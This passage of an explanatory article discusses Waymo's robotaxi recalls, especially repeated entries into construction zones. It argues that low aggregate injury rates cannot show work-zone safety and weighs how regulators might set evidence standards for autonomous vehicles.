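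According to Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?*, the construction-zone recall was Waymo's sixth. Earlier recalls concerned flooded roads, stopped school buses, towed vehicles, and low-speed collisions with chains, gates and utility poles.

### How both can be true

A fleet can have a low injury rate and still repeat a dangerous error, because the error is rare and usually does no harm. The recall report lists 13 entries into construction zones in April and May. If three of them had each caused an injury crash, Waymo's total in the example with 1,000 human crashes would rise from 200 to 203, and the reduction would still round to 80%. A crash record of this size therefore cannot show whether the cars handle work zones safely.

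The incidents do not show that Waymo's cars are more dangerous than human drivers overall. They do not give a failure rate even for work zones, because the report omits the number of zones the cars passed correctly. Thirteen errors in 100 zones would be alarming, but 13 in 100,000 might compare well with human drivers.

The lack of reported collisions or injuries is also weak evidence that the error is harmless. Waymo says the November encounters on the freeway near Burlingame caused none, and the recall report mentions none in the earlier cases. But even if all 16 entries were independent and ended without a collision, the chance of a collision per entry could be as high as 17%, at 95% confidence. Seven cars made the same mistake on the same day, so the entries were not independent and the evidence is even weaker.

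### How much evidence is enough?

One argument for relying on outcomes is that waiting for a proof can leave people injured in crashes that the cars would have avoided. In the example, human drivers would have had 800 more injury crashes over the same distance. A regulator who kept the cars off the road until someone proved the planner correct would have allowed those crashes, and the proof would still have depended on assumptions about perception and other drivers. Measured injuries also reflect the effects of every component, whether or not anyone can explain how it works.

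But a company can collect this evidence only after deployment, and it applies only to the software and roads it came from, so Waymo's record cannot support a competitor's first release. Waymo does not rely on outcomes alone and argues that no single measure can establish the safety of an autonomous vehicle.

Those who want stronger independent evidence can point to November, when Waymo's cars entered another work zone after the company had investigated the problem, changed its software and judged the cars ready to return. California now wants to review the evidence before they go back on the freeways. *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, from the FIA, an international federation of motoring organisations, describes the UN rules as a beginning and not a definitive validation of the technology.

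Independent reviewers face the same technical limits as the company, so they could not prove a full cost network safe either. They could still test the car in many unfamiliar work zones, or require a written constraint that keeps it out of lanes behind detected cones. Engineers can verify that the software applies such a constraint. Reviewers would then still need evidence that the car detects the cones and has a safe alternative to entering the lane.

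Another view is that matching a human driver is too low a standard, because every car with the same software may make the same mistake, while a human driver's mistake usually isn't repeated by other drivers. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues' target of one death per billion hours is about 270 times stricter than the American death rate that Kalra and Paddock used, assuming an average speed of 25 mph. The objection is that a stricter standard could keep cars that would already reduce injuries off the road, and that no company could demonstrate such a low death rate through test driving.

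Raising the required average would also do little about the construction-zone problem. A fleet with 95% fewer injury crashes could still drive through closed lanes a few times a year. To prevent that, a regulator would need a separate limit for that failure, with its own tests and a count of how many work zones the cars encounter.
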